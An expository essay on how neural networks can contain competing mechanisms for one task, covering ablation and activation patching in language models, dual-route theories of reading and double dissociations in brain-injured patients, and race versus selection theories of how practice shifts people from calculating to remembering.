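# Competing mechanisms for the same task in neural networks, and which one governs behavior on new inputs

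## How one task can have two mechanisms

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers, rather than following rules a programmer wrote. A trained network may contain more than one mechanism that can produce the right answers to the same task. For instance, it may store some answers and also have a general procedure for working them out. When the mechanisms agree, the network's score does not show whether one or both of them produced the answers. On new kinds of inputs they can disagree, and the network's behavior then depends on which one prevails.

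English question formation is a small, well-studied example. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) uses the statement "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait." An English speaker turns this into a question by moving "does" to the front. Two different rules give that result. One moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence to the front. The other finds the main verb, "move", and moves its auxiliary to the front. The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The main-verb rule produces the correct question, "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule produces the ungrammatical "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?"

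McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, turned this contrast into a test for networks. They left every question of the "walrus who doesn't sing" type out of the training data, so that every training question fit both rules, and then tested the networks on the missing type. Because the networks often garbled the rest of the sentence, they scored only the first word of the question, which is enough to tell the rules apart when the two auxiliaries differ. In the version of the data that Ahuja and colleagues used, the training data includes statements of the missing type, but only with the instruction to copy them, so the unfamiliarity of the sentence can't easily explain a wrong question.

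McCoy and colleagues trained several network designs, including an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word. The LSTM got 98% of whole sentences right on ordinary test items, but it fronted the main verb's auxiliary only 5% of the time on sentences where the rules give different answers. The GRU, a similar design, scored 77% on the ordinary items and 78% on the sentences that separate the rules. All four figures are medians over 100 training runs. Choosing between the two designs by their ordinary scores would have favored the LSTM, which usually failed to follow the English rule.

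These results show which rule a network's answers follow, but not whether the network also contains the other rule. Ahuja and colleagues later found a working version of each rule in a single trained network by switching off different sets of its parts.

### The parts of a network, and ways to disturb them

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights. Training, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it, is a repeated cycle: the system makes predictions on a batch of examples, measures how far they fall from the correct answers (the loss), and adjusts the weights to make the loss smaller. Many training set-ups add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total as

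loss = prediction loss + α × ½ × (size of the weights)²

where α sets how heavily the penalty counts. Two mechanisms that give identical answers may need very different amounts of weight to do so, and under weight decay that difference can affect which of them grows.

Most current language models are transformers, which process tokens (words or pieces of words) in a series of layers. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another, and blocks called MLPs process each position separately. Each head and MLP reads from a shared running total and adds its output to it. The values that a part produces on a particular input are its activations. At the end, the network gives every possible answer a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities.

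A route, or mechanism, is whatever carries the network from input to answer on a task. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out a computation. In practice, researchers identify circuits by performance. For example, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as any sparse set of parts and connections that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on the task. A subnetwork is what remains after someone removes chosen parts and leaves the other weights unchanged.

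Researchers find out what a part of a network does by disturbing it. Ablation disables the part, usually by replacing its activations with zero or with their average. (Google's glossary uses "ablation" to mean retraining the network without the part, which is a different test because retraining would let the network build a substitute.) Activation patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the model's activations on the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome toward Paris, that part handles information about which landmark the prompt names. Patching a wrong activation into a good run shows whether the part was necessary, and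 patching a good activation into a spoiled run shows whether it was sufficient. The two tests can give quite different results.

Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, even if the network has never seen them. Inputs that differ in kind from the training data are off-distribution, as the question about the walrus who doesn't sing was for McCoy's networks. A conflict input is one on which two mechanisms give different answers, so the network's output shows which one determined it.

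### Two routes that add up

Since the parts of a transformer write into a shared total, Heimersheim and Nanda treat each part as adding some amount to the logits, up to a rescaling step near the end. Whole routes can be modeled the same way. Varma and colleagues, in a deliberately simple simulation, write the logit of each answer as a weighted sum of what a generalizing circuit (G) and a memorizing circuit (M) contribute:

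total logit = w_G × (logit from G) + w_M × (logit from M)

Suppose a network has two routes, A and B, and two possible answers, x and y. On a familiar input, both routes favor x, with A adding 4 to its logit and B adding 3. On a new input, A still adds 4 to x's logit, but B adds 5 to y's.

| | Familiar input: logits of x and y | Answer | New input: logits of x and y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
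| Intact network | 7 and 0 | x | 4 and 5 | y |
| Route A removed | 3 and 0 | x | 0 and 5 | y |
| Route B removed | 4 and 0 | x | 4 and 0 | x |

Removing either route leaves the answer unchanged on the familiar input, but on the new input B determines the answer, and removing B flips it. An experimenter who tested only familiar inputs would have had no warning of this. Recording logits as well as answers might have misled them, because removing A lowers the logit by 4 points and removing B lowers it by 3, which makes A look stronger. A route's contribution depends on the input. B adds 3 points on the familiar input and 5 on the new one, and the second value can't be inferred from measurements on the familiar input. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point about patching generally, noting that its results hold for the prompts used and don't show how the model behaves on others.

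Recording logits can still help show that there are two routes. In the table, accuracy on the familiar input stays perfect after either removal, but the lead of x over y drops from 7 to 3 or 4. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) observes that causes in neural networks generally add in this way, so that each leaves a measurable trace, but worries about cases where they don't. If two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock would have broken it, then taking away one rock changes nothing, and a search that removes one cause at a time finds neither. A network could behave like this wherever a downstream part saturates, so that a second input adds almost nothing to the first. Patching in the sufficient direction avoids this problem, because restoring either route alone in a corrupted run brings the answer back. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated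 simultaneous redundancy of this strict kind in a large language model.

Backups, by contrast, are well documented. The small language model GPT-2 completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and three attention heads account for much of this answer. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three changes the lead of "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight other heads make up most of the loss. Removing all eleven together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements on single parts of the intact network can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from a part that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads first and then look for parts whose removal has begun to matter.

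Researchers disagree about whether such backups are really dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many compensating parts were opposing the main signal all along, and that ablation releases them. They reduced the signal in steps instead of deleting it. A dormant backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some threshold, then rise. The responses they measured, mostly on a true-or-false task in four language models, were close to a straight line. The seven GPT-2 name heads that fitted this pattern all opposed the main signal. This is fairly strong evidence against a switch in the parts they examined, though three of the ten GPT-2 heads their method could test did not fit. On either account, removing one part changes another's contribution, so the fixed 4 and 3 in the table are a simplification. In a real network, removing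 A might well leave B adding more than 3.

### Presence, contribution and control

Three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence: that the network contains a route, that it uses the route, and that it will behave as the route predicts.

Evidence that a mechanism is present often comes from a probe, a small classifier trained to read some piece of information from a network's activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer with an accuracy of 0.739, 37 times the chance level, on trials where the model had answered incorrectly, so the information was present but did not govern the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, found mismatches in both directions between what probes can read and what affects the prediction. In the last layer, probes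 could read the count from the positions showing the objects, yet patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching the same positions flipped the prediction, although probes could read little from them. Finding information with a probe also doesn't show that the network has a mechanism to carry it to the answer.

Circuits that look different can also implement the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but each circuit also worked on the other kinds of words, and a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers on a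 task with two cues, one calling for a copy from the prompt and the other for a memorized pairing. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules depended on different groups of components in six of these models, and their method distinguished the two rules there.

Researchers use ablation and patching to test whether a part of a network causally contributes to a behavior. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a part can matter causally while its job remains unknown, since several accounts of what it does may predict the same damage. A part's contribution also depends on the inputs used to measure it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), a review, cites a finding that 70–90% of the attention heads in the language model BERT can be removed with little loss of performance. That finding applies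 to the tasks the researchers tested, and a head that does little on those tasks could be decisive on others. The usual score for a proposed circuit has a similar problem. This score, called faithfulness, measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of candidate circuits under one standard way of disabling the rest of the network. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the discovery method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the worse held-out behavior.

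A route has control when it determines the output on a conflict input, so control can be tested only on conflict inputs. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives a second example, after the walrus sentences. Its models had to learn a rule about the roles that tokens play in a sequence, but in some training sets particular tokens were paired with particular roles, so a model could rely on the tokens instead. The researchers then tested the models with the pairings reversed. Models trained on a small vocabulary with the pairing at full strength failed this test, while models trained on a larger vocabulary passed at every pairing strength.

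A failure of that sort shows that token associations governed the answers, but not that the rule was present but overridden, because the model may never have acquired it. A route that controls the output on an input must contribute there, and to contribute it must be present, but a route can be present without contributing, or contribute without having control. In the table's new input, route A contributes (without it, y would lead by 5 instead of 1), but B still has control. On some other new input, A might add 6 to x and take control. Which route has control therefore depends on the pair of routes being compared and the class of inputs.

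### Stored answers and wrong rules

A memorizing route retrieves stored answers for particular training examples. An algorithmic route computes the answer with a procedure that also works on inputs the network has never seen. A shortcut relies on a feature that predicts the answer in training but not in general. People often lump shortcuts together with memorization because both let a network score well without doing what its makers intended.

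Memorization and shortcut learning fail on different inputs. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but dropped to guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by location. A network that had only memorized its training pictures would already have failed on new pictures with the same layout, so the usual test on held-out data detects memorization but misses shortcuts. The paper also describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals by recognizing the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and combining that with how common pneumonia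 was there. It failed on scans from new hospitals.

The distinction between memorization and shortcut learning is less clear outside the taxonomy. Geirhos and colleagues' examples of shortcut learning include a student who passes a history exam by memorizing the textbook. This is plainly memorization, and it counts as a shortcut only because the exam repeats the book.

The first-auxiliary rule is a general rule, but the wrong one for English. It stores no sentences, and it gives a definite answer for any statement with an auxiliary, however long or unfamiliar. In *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021), transformers produced the correct first word on a median of 0.03% of the separating sentences, with almost no variation between training runs. A network picking one of the two auxiliaries at random would have been right about half the time, so a network that scores this close to zero must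 be systematically wrong, as it would be if it followed the first-auxiliary rule.

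## Reading disorders and the logic of double dissociation

Psychologists debated whether one task can have two mechanisms decades before researchers began removing attention heads from language models. Their best-known case is reading single words aloud. A skilled reader can pronounce both "yacht", which breaks the usual spelling rules, and "slint", which is not a word. The dual-route account explains this with two routes from print to speech. The lexical route looks up the whole word in a mental store of spellings and pronunciations. The sublexical route divides the word into letters and letter groups, such as "th", and turns each into a sound by rule. The lexical route resembles a memorizing route and the sublexical route resembles an algorithmic one, except that its rules give the wrong pronunciation for some real words.

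| | Regular word ("mint") | Exception word ("yacht") | Nonword ("slint") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical route alone | correct | correct | no stored answer |
| Sublexical route alone | correct | rhymes with "matched" | correct |

Both routes pronounce regular words correctly, so these words can't show which route a reader is using. Exception words can, because they are conflict inputs, on which the two routes give different pronunciations. Nonwords show whether the sublexical route works. The account also predicts two reading disorders. Someone who lost only the lexical route would still read regular words and nonwords but would pronounce exception words by rule. Someone who lost only the sublexical route would still read familiar words, both regular and exception, but would fail on nonwords.

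### Three reading disorders

Some people with brain injuries come close to these predictions. In surface dyslexia, patients have the most trouble with exception words. The patient K.T., whose case Bullinaria (2005) reviews in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, read regular words and nonwords perfectly but only 47% of common exception words and 26% of rare ones. Two patients described by Coltheart, Masterson and colleagues in *Surface dyslexia* often read "broad" as "brode" and "steak" as "steek", as an intact sublexical route would. They also took "soar" to mean a tool for cutting and "route" to mean part of a tree, as if they were working out meanings from the sounds.

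Phonological dyslexia is the opposite pattern. The patient W.B. read 90% of real words but could not read even the simplest nonwords.

Deep dyslexia is stranger, because patients misread words as others with related meanings. G.R. was a 20-year-old soldier when a bullet passed through the left side of his brain in 1944. Two decades later Marshall and Newcombe (1966), in *Syntactic and Semantic Errors in Paralexia*, showed him about 2,000 words. He read "antique" as "vase" and "canary" as "parrot". In a sample of about 1,000 words he read 45% of nouns correctly, 16% of adjectives and 6% of verbs, and he read none of the 20 prepositions they tried. He could repeat spoken words without error, so he could produce the sounds.

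The patient G.R. once read "guilty" as "hangman", a word related in meaning but not in sound. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) explains that the dominant theory held that readers must convert print into sound before they can understand it. G.R. had evidently reached the meaning some other way, which is good evidence for a direct route from print to meaning. His error is weaker evidence about the two routes for reading aloud, because his injury had affected much of his language, and Marshall and Newcombe first explained the error as a fault in turning a word's mental dictionary entry into speech. By 1973 they had a diagram with two routes, one through letter-sound rules and one through meaning.

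### How the routes settle a disagreement

In some early versions of the account, the two routes raced and the winner controlled the response. Readers would then rhyme "pint" with "mint" whenever the sublexical route won, but healthy readers usually pronounce exception words correctly, only more slowly. In 1977 the psychologist Jonathan Baron suggested a better comparison, likening the routes to two hoses filling the same bucket.

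The dual-route cascaded model, a computer program that Max Coltheart and colleagues describe in *DRC* (2001), works in this additive way. It runs in small time steps called cycles. On the lexical side, letters activate the stored spellings of words that contain them, these activate stored pronunciations, and the pronunciations activate units for individual speech sounds. The sublexical side starts on cycle 10 with the first letter, takes in one more letter every 17 cycles, and activates the same units. The program responds once the leading sounds reach a fixed level of activation.

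When the routes disagree, the outcome depends on how strongly and how early each one activates its sounds, and no separate component decides between them. The modelers had to set the strengths carefully because the program misreads nonwords if the lexical route is too strong and regularizes exception words if it is too weak. Either route can therefore control the pronunciation, depending on the settings and the word.

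The model also explains some details of normal reading. In the dual-route explanation, as Kinoshita, Lupker and Rastle describe it, exception words are slow to read because the conflict between the routes takes time to resolve. The delay is larger for rare words because stored pronunciations of common words arrive before the sublexical route can interfere. Since that route works from left to right, an irregularity near the start of a word should cause a longer delay than one near the end. Both the program and human readers show this pattern, with the longest delay for "chef", a shorter one for "shoe" and the shortest for "crow". These delays are evidence that the routes compete in readers without brain injuries.

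Coltheart and colleagues could imitate surface dyslexia by slowing access to the stored spellings and phonological dyslexia by slowing the sublexical route. According to Davies, they found it trivially easy to produce extreme forms that no patient has shown, such as failing completely on nonwords while reading everything else perfectly. Coltheart answers that the model describes how people read but doesn't specify how the brain lays out the routes, so it doesn't predict that an injury could remove one route and spare the other. This is a fair answer, but it means that the absence of such patients isn't evidence against the model.

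### Reading without a separate rule system

Seidenberg and McClelland challenged the premise that exception words and nonwords need different mechanisms. Their 1989 network used one set of weights for every kind of word, and after training on 2,897 one-syllable words it pronounced more than 97% of them correctly. It did worse on nonwords, scoring 68% on one set, while a program that extracted letter-sound rules from the same training words scored about 98%. Plaut, McClelland, Seidenberg and Patterson improved the way the network represented letters and sounds, and their 1996 version learned all 2,998 of its training words and read nonwords about as well as adults. It still misread some nonwords that people find easy, such as "jinje", whose ending appeared in no training word.

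Bullinaria shows how a single set of weights can handle both regular words and exceptions. He gave a partly trained reading network extra practice on one word and measured the effect on its accuracy for "tint". Practice on "dint" raised that accuracy, practice on "pint" lowered it, and practice on "comb" made little difference. Words with consistent pronunciations reinforce one another, so the network learns them quickly. Training on similarly spelled regular words works against an exception word, which must appear often to compensate. The network therefore learns regular and common words more easily, without any rules or word list.

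Evidence from patients supports this view. Behrmann reports on M.P., who had trouble reading irregularly spelled words. How consistently similar-looking words are pronounced affected M.P.'s reading of regular words, irregular words and nonwords in parallel ways. A single graded procedure would produce this pattern more naturally than a rule system with a separate word store.

K.T. was harder to explain. When Plaut and colleagues damaged their network enough to lower its accuracy on rare exception words to K.T.'s level, it also became very poor at nonwords, which K.T. read perfectly. They got a closer match by training the network with outside input that stood in for help from the word's meaning. The direct pathway from letters to sounds then never fully learned the rare exception words. On its own, it read about 70% of them after 400 passes through the training data, and only about 30% after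 2,000. Removing the help from meaning after 400 passes gave a pattern like M.P.'s, and removing it after 2,000 gave one like K.T.'s.

So the rival account also has two routes, as Seidenberg and McClelland said in their original paper. Plaut (1999) describes the approach as allowing structure within the reading system but using the same kind of processing throughout. Researchers still dispute whether the direct route applies rules and always fails on exceptions, or learns graded associations that cover some exceptions too.

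The simulation also suggests that a route may be weak because another route handled part of the task during training, even if the two can operate independently afterward. Plaut proposed that some people with damaged knowledge of word meanings still read exception words normally because their direct route had learned more before the injury. Coltheart calls this explanation circular, since researchers usually have no record of how a patient's routes divided the task beforehand. Researchers who study artificial networks can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the network before they damage it.

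### Regular and irregular past tenses

A similar dispute concerns verbs. Steven Pinker and Michael Ullman argued that English speakers retrieve irregular past tenses such as "went" from memory and form regular ones such as "walked" by rule. They cited some impairments that affected irregular verbs more and others that affected regular verbs more. Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg replied with a network in which one integrated system handles both kinds of verb but relies on its parts to different degrees for each.

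McClelland and Lupyan, in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, show how easily opposite deficits can arise. Their single network learned all of its regular and irregular past tenses. When they removed 80% of its connections before training, it learned 75% of the regular forms and 22% of the irregular ones. In another version they kept every connection but hid the regular ending 60% of the time, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing the faint final sound of "liked". That network got 38% of the regular forms and 97% of the irregular ones right.

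The hearing problem degraded the examples the network learned from but left the network itself intact. A researcher who saw only these scores might wrongly conclude that there was one mechanism for rules and another for exceptions. McClelland and Lupyan don't defend the simulation as a realistic model of any child. Because it simulates damage present from the start of learning, it is weaker evidence about adults who lose an ability they already had.

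### What a double dissociation rules out

In 1955, Hans-Lukas Teuber defined a double dissociation as requiring two patients with injuries in different places, each impaired on a task that the other performs normally. Psychologists later dropped the requirement about location and used the pattern as evidence for separate mental components, wherever they are in the brain.

One patient is not enough to show that two tasks use separate mechanisms, because one task may be harder. A person who can read common words but not rare ones probably finds rare words harder, rather than having lost a separate mechanism for them. Even two patients with opposite patterns are not always enough. Suppose a single system performs both tasks, and mild damage leaves patient A with scores of 90 and 60 on tasks I and II, while severe damage leaves patient B with 20 and 30. Each patient does better on a different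 task, but they differ only in how badly the system is damaged.

Tim Shallice therefore recommended comparing the patients with each other on each task. If one system does both tasks, and losing capacity never improves performance, then the patient with more capacity left must do at least as well on both. The single-system explanation therefore fails if each patient beats the other on one task. (State-trace analysis is a more general test based on the same reasoning.) Two patients in Bullinaria's review meet Shallice's standard. C.A.V. read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while P.W. read 13% of abstract words and 67% of concrete ones.

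Passing Shallice's test rules out a single pool of capacity but leaves many other possibilities. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, points out that some people are allergic to prawns and others to peanuts, yet the same digestive system handles both, apart from some small chemical differences. Backups can also produce a double dissociation. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally use the legs and the right hand. Someone with an injured right hand can't write on the blackboard but can pick fruit with the left, while someone with injured legs can't pick fruit but can write from a chair. The dissociation comes entirely from the backups available for each task. GPT-2 has backup heads, which could produce the same pattern when researchers compare ablations.

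Davies accepts that a double dissociation does not logically guarantee separate mechanisms, but he denies that psychologists needed a guarantee. He says they were choosing the best available explanation, as other scientists do. A double dissociation favors separate mechanisms if it is more likely in a system that has them than in one that does not. How much more likely depends on how damage affects a system without separate mechanisms.

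### Damaging networks whose structure is known

Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, tested this on a network that he and Shallice had built to study deep dyslexia. The network reads words by way of their meanings. Forward connections lead from the letters to a rough version of the meaning, and a loop of "clean-up" connections refines it. Removing 20% of the forward connections severely impaired abstract words and did much less harm to concrete ones. Removing 70% of the clean-up connections harmed concrete words more than abstract ones. Concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so they gained more from the clean-up and depended less on the rough version.

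Both sets of connections were used to read both abstract and concrete words. One set produced a first guess, and the other corrected it. An investigator would have been right to infer from the lesions that the two sets had different functions, but wrong to conclude that one was for abstract words and the other for concrete words.

Bullinaria and Nick Chater had reached a more conservative conclusion about networks in which every unit contributes to every task. They found double dissociations in small networks, but these disappeared as the networks grew and the work spread over more units. Only a single dissociation remained, with regular items more robust than irregular ones. Bullinaria later traced the difference to the size of individual contributions. In a network with 30 hidden units (the units between input and output), many single connections contributed more than the whole sum that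 determined the output, because large positive and negative contributions canceled out. Removing one of these connections could push the output in either direction. With 100 hidden units, very few connections had so much influence. He advises using tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires.

Larger networks can still produce misleading double dissociations. Bullinaria trained a 100-unit network on regular items and on irregular items that appeared about 30 times as often, so that regularity and frequency gave roughly equal advantages. Removing a few units or connections mostly impaired performance on the regular items, while removing many mostly impaired performance on the irregular ones. He could get a double dissociation that passes Shallice's test by choosing the right amounts of two kinds of damage. This took careful balancing, but irregular words do tend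 to be common in real languages, since rare ones drop out of use or become regular.

Juola and Plunkett (1998) argued in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* that a double dissociation can also arise by chance. Random damage affects some items more than others, so if an experimenter damages a single-route network often enough, the most extreme cases in each direction will look like opposite selective deficits. A later study by Plunkett and Bandelow, which Davies reviews, shows how rare such cases can be. They made 13,720 damaged copies of a network that produced plurals and past tenses, removing a random 1% of the connections from each. They counted a verb type as intact if it kept at least 95% of its original performance and as impaired if it kept no more than 50%. Regular verbs were intact and irregular verbs impaired in 126 copies, while only one copy showed the reverse.

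Davies estimates from these counts that two randomly chosen copies would form a double dissociation about 1.3 times in a million. If that rate carried over to people, a double dissociation in two patients chosen at random would be strong evidence against a single route, provided that two routes made it more likely. But neurologists publish striking cases rather than random ones, and readers seldom know how many unremarkable cases went unreported. At Plunkett and Bandelow's rate, neurologists who examined 100 patients would have less than a 1% chance of finding the rarer pattern, but they would probably find it if they examined many thousands.

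Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, needed far fewer cases. Their network was simpler than Plaut's. Its letter units connected directly to 113 features of meaning, which were also connected to each other. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, then made ten copies of each version, giving 100 simulated patients. Removing random connections from a single set, those between letters and meanings, produced both patterns of impairment. Most patients did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage from 10% to 80%, some did worse on concrete words.

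However, the standard for a deficit was low. Malharin and colleagues measured how far the network's output lay from the correct meaning, and counted a patient as having a deficit if the distance was greater for one kind of word. Damage impaired both kinds, so the deficits were disproportionate rather than pure. If performance on two tasks is similar and damage adds some randomness, a few patients will do worse on one task and a few on the other. The result is therefore poor evidence about cases as clear as K.T. and W.B. It bears more directly on C.A.V. and P.W., who were also impaired on both kinds of word. Malharin and colleagues note that many researchers accept such cases as double dissociations.

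### Averages and lesions chosen in advance

The pattern across all 100 patients is more informative than the exceptions. After damage to the connections among the meaning features, almost every patient did worse on concrete words, apart from a few borderline cases when damage was slight. Reading concrete words evidently depended especially on these connections. Plaut had drawn a similar lesson from his own network, where lesions of the same size in the same place had varied effects. The effects of a single lesion may be a misleading guide to what a set of connections does, but averaging over many random lesions of the same size removes most of that variation. Plunkett and Bandelow argue that a single route should make one deficit much more common than the other, as it did in their results, by 126 to 1, whereas a two-route account does not predict this imbalance.

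Averaging can't distinguish a dedicated route from a shared part that one task uses more heavily. Plaut's forward and clean-up connections would pass a test based on averages, although both serve both kinds of word. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher needs to predict, before damaging anything, which errors will follow from damage to particular connections. The dual-route account of reading predicts that disabling the lexical route should make "pint" rhyme with "mint" but leave the pronunciation of "slint" unchanged. Researchers have since made comparable predictions about attention heads that copy text in language models. With a precise prediction, even a single dissociation can be useful if, as Chater observes, a whole class of models can't reproduce it. This is why K.T.'s perfect nonword reading was evidence against an account based on the direct pathway alone.

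A double dissociation is also stronger evidence for two routes when the injuries are known to be in different regions of the brain. Davies illustrates this with an imaginary two-region brain. He assumes that a single-route brain produces a double dissociation in one of every 1,000 pairs of patients, and that a two-route brain has an even chance of keeping its routes in separate regions. If the routes are separate, injuries to different regions produce a double dissociation one time in ten. With no information about where the injuries are, a double dissociation is 25.5 times as likely under two routes as under one. If the injuries are known to be in different regions, the ratio rises to 50.5.

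The exact ratios depend on numbers Davies made up for illustration, but the increase also requires each route to be in the same region in both patients. If the routes were as likely to be swapped between the patients as not, the ratio would fall back to 25.5. Two training runs of the same network design can differ in this way because they start from different random weights, so a researcher comparing lesions across runs has to locate the routes separately in each.

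## How control shifts between calculating and remembering in people and animals

Practice can change which route a healthy person uses. Children first add 4 and 3 by counting, and later remember that the answer is 7. They can still count when they need to, so the earlier route remains but no longer supplies the answer.

Psychologists have proposed three principles to explain how control passes from one route to another. In a race, both routes start and the first to finish determines the response. With selection, the person commits to one route at the start and the other does not run. With weighting by reliability, the more reliable route has more influence on the response.

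Practice experiments rarely include problems on which counting and remembering would give different answers, because both normally lead to the correct one. Researchers therefore infer which method people used from their response times, their own reports and their performance on unpracticed problems.

### A race between the algorithm and memory

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that people begin a new task with a general algorithm and store a memory, called an instance, each time they solve a problem. When the problem comes up again, the algorithm and the retrieval of each stored instance start together, and whichever finishes first controls the response.

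Suppose that the algorithm always takes 2 seconds. The time needed to retrieve one instance varies at random, following an exponential distribution with a mean of 6 seconds, so that many retrievals are quick and a few are very slow. With n instances in memory, the chance that none has arrived after 2 seconds is e^(−2n/6). The chance that memory finishes first is therefore

P(memory first) = 1 − e^(−n/3)

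| Earlier exposures to the problem | Chance that memory finishes first | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 seconds |
| 1 | 0.28 | 1.70 seconds |
| 3 | 0.63 | 1.26 seconds |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.58 seconds |

Neither process gets faster with practice in this example. The algorithm always takes 2 seconds and retrieving any one instance takes 6 seconds on average, but the quickest of ten instances takes 0.6 seconds on average. The algorithm still runs on every trial, even when it almost never determines the answer.

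The exact probabilities depend on the algorithm always taking the same time. In an appendix, Logan analyzes a version in which the algorithm's time also varies exponentially. With the same averages of 2 and 6 seconds, memory would finish first with probability 0.25, 0.50 and 0.77 after one, three and ten exposures. These probabilities are lower than with a fixed time because the algorithm sometimes finishes very quickly.

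Logan showed that a race among instances should make response times fall roughly as a power function of practice:

response time = a + b × N^(−c)

Here N is the number of times the person has met the problem, a is the fastest time they could ever reach, b is the amount they can improve and c is the rate of learning. The formula describes gains that are large at first and then get smaller. Psychologists already knew that many skills follow such a curve, but Logan also predicted that the standard deviation of the times should shrink with the same exponent c.

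The main test used alphabet arithmetic, in which participants judged whether equations such as E + 5 = J were true (J is five letters after E). They typically reported counting through the alphabet, and each extra count added about 400 to 500 milliseconds to their response times. Each participant saw 80 problems, with addends from 2 to 5, 72 times each over 12 sessions. Power functions with a shared exponent described the averages and standard deviations of response times reasonably well for addends of 2, 3 and 4.

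For addends of 5, the curve broke after about 24 presentations and then fell faster. Many participants said they had deliberately memorized these problems because they were the hardest. When Logan tried out the task, he remembered G + 5 = L as "Gordon Logan". He acknowledged that the break was inconsistent with the theory, because a race among instances that accumulate automatically does not predict a sudden change.

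Other experiments better supported the idea that people store particular answers. Participants decided whether four-letter strings were English words. Over 16 presentations, they sped up much more on repeated strings than on new ones, even when the strings were not words. An improvement in the general procedure should have helped just as much with new strings.

### Choosing a route at the outset

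Rickard (1997), in *Bending the Power Law*, agreed that people move from calculating to remembering but denied that the two run at the same time, with the first to finish giving the answer. In Rickard's component power laws theory, a person can complete only one retrieval from memory at a time. The steps of mental arithmetic are also retrievals, since an adult recalls that 17 − 4 is 13. A person therefore can't calculate an answer and retrieve it directly at the same time.

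A brief competition between direct retrieval and the first step of the algorithm determines the choice. In Rickard's simulation, both become active when the problem appears, and the one that reaches a threshold first suppresses the other. Practice strengthens a single stored representation of each problem until direct retrieval regularly wins. Later steps of the algorithm don't affect the choice, however long they take.

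Rickard tested the theory with an invented operation called pound arithmetic. To solve 4 # 17, participants subtracted 4 from 17 to get 13, added 1 to get 14, and added that to 17 to get 31. They practiced 12 problems for 90 rounds over five sessions, and after a third of the trials they reported whether they had used the algorithm, remembered the answer or done something else. Eighteen participants switched to remembering, and by about the 60th exposure to each problem they reported remembering on nearly every trial. For 41% of the problems, the reports changed from algorithm to memory and never changed back.

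The overall response times did not follow a power function. Plotted on logarithmic scales, where a power function makes a straight line if the fastest possible time is negligible, they showed a clear bend during the switch from calculating to remembering. When Rickard separated the trials by strategy, each set followed its own power function. One other participant, who reported using the algorithm almost throughout, showed no bend. This person's times still got shorter, which Logan's original assumption of a constant algorithm time can't explain.

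In this experiment, both theories accounted for 94% of the variation, but Rickard's used nine adjustable parameters and Logan's used five. The visible bend was a better reason than the fit to prefer Rickard's account. Rickard's theory fit better than Logan's in a second experiment, on alphabet arithmetic with addends of 3, 5 and 7. It accounted for 97% of the variation with ten adjustable parameters, while Logan's accounted for 95% with fifteen.

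The second experiment also produced a result that a race does not easily explain. Participants reported remembering on 79% of trials with an addend of 3, 79% with 5 and 80% with 7. In a race, memory should win more often when the algorithm is slower. Doubling the algorithm's time in the earlier example from 2 seconds to 4 would raise memory's chance of winning after one exposure from 0.28 to 0.49. Rickard's theory predicts no difference, because the first step is to count one letter forward whatever the addend.

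The evidence for the power functions is less secure. Anglim (2011) reviews work by Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, who concluded that the power law of practice resulted from averaging and that exponential curves usually fitted individual people better. A group average can also look smooth when each person switches abruptly at a different time. The equal rates of remembering for different addends are stronger evidence against the race, since they don't depend on the exact shape of a learning curve.

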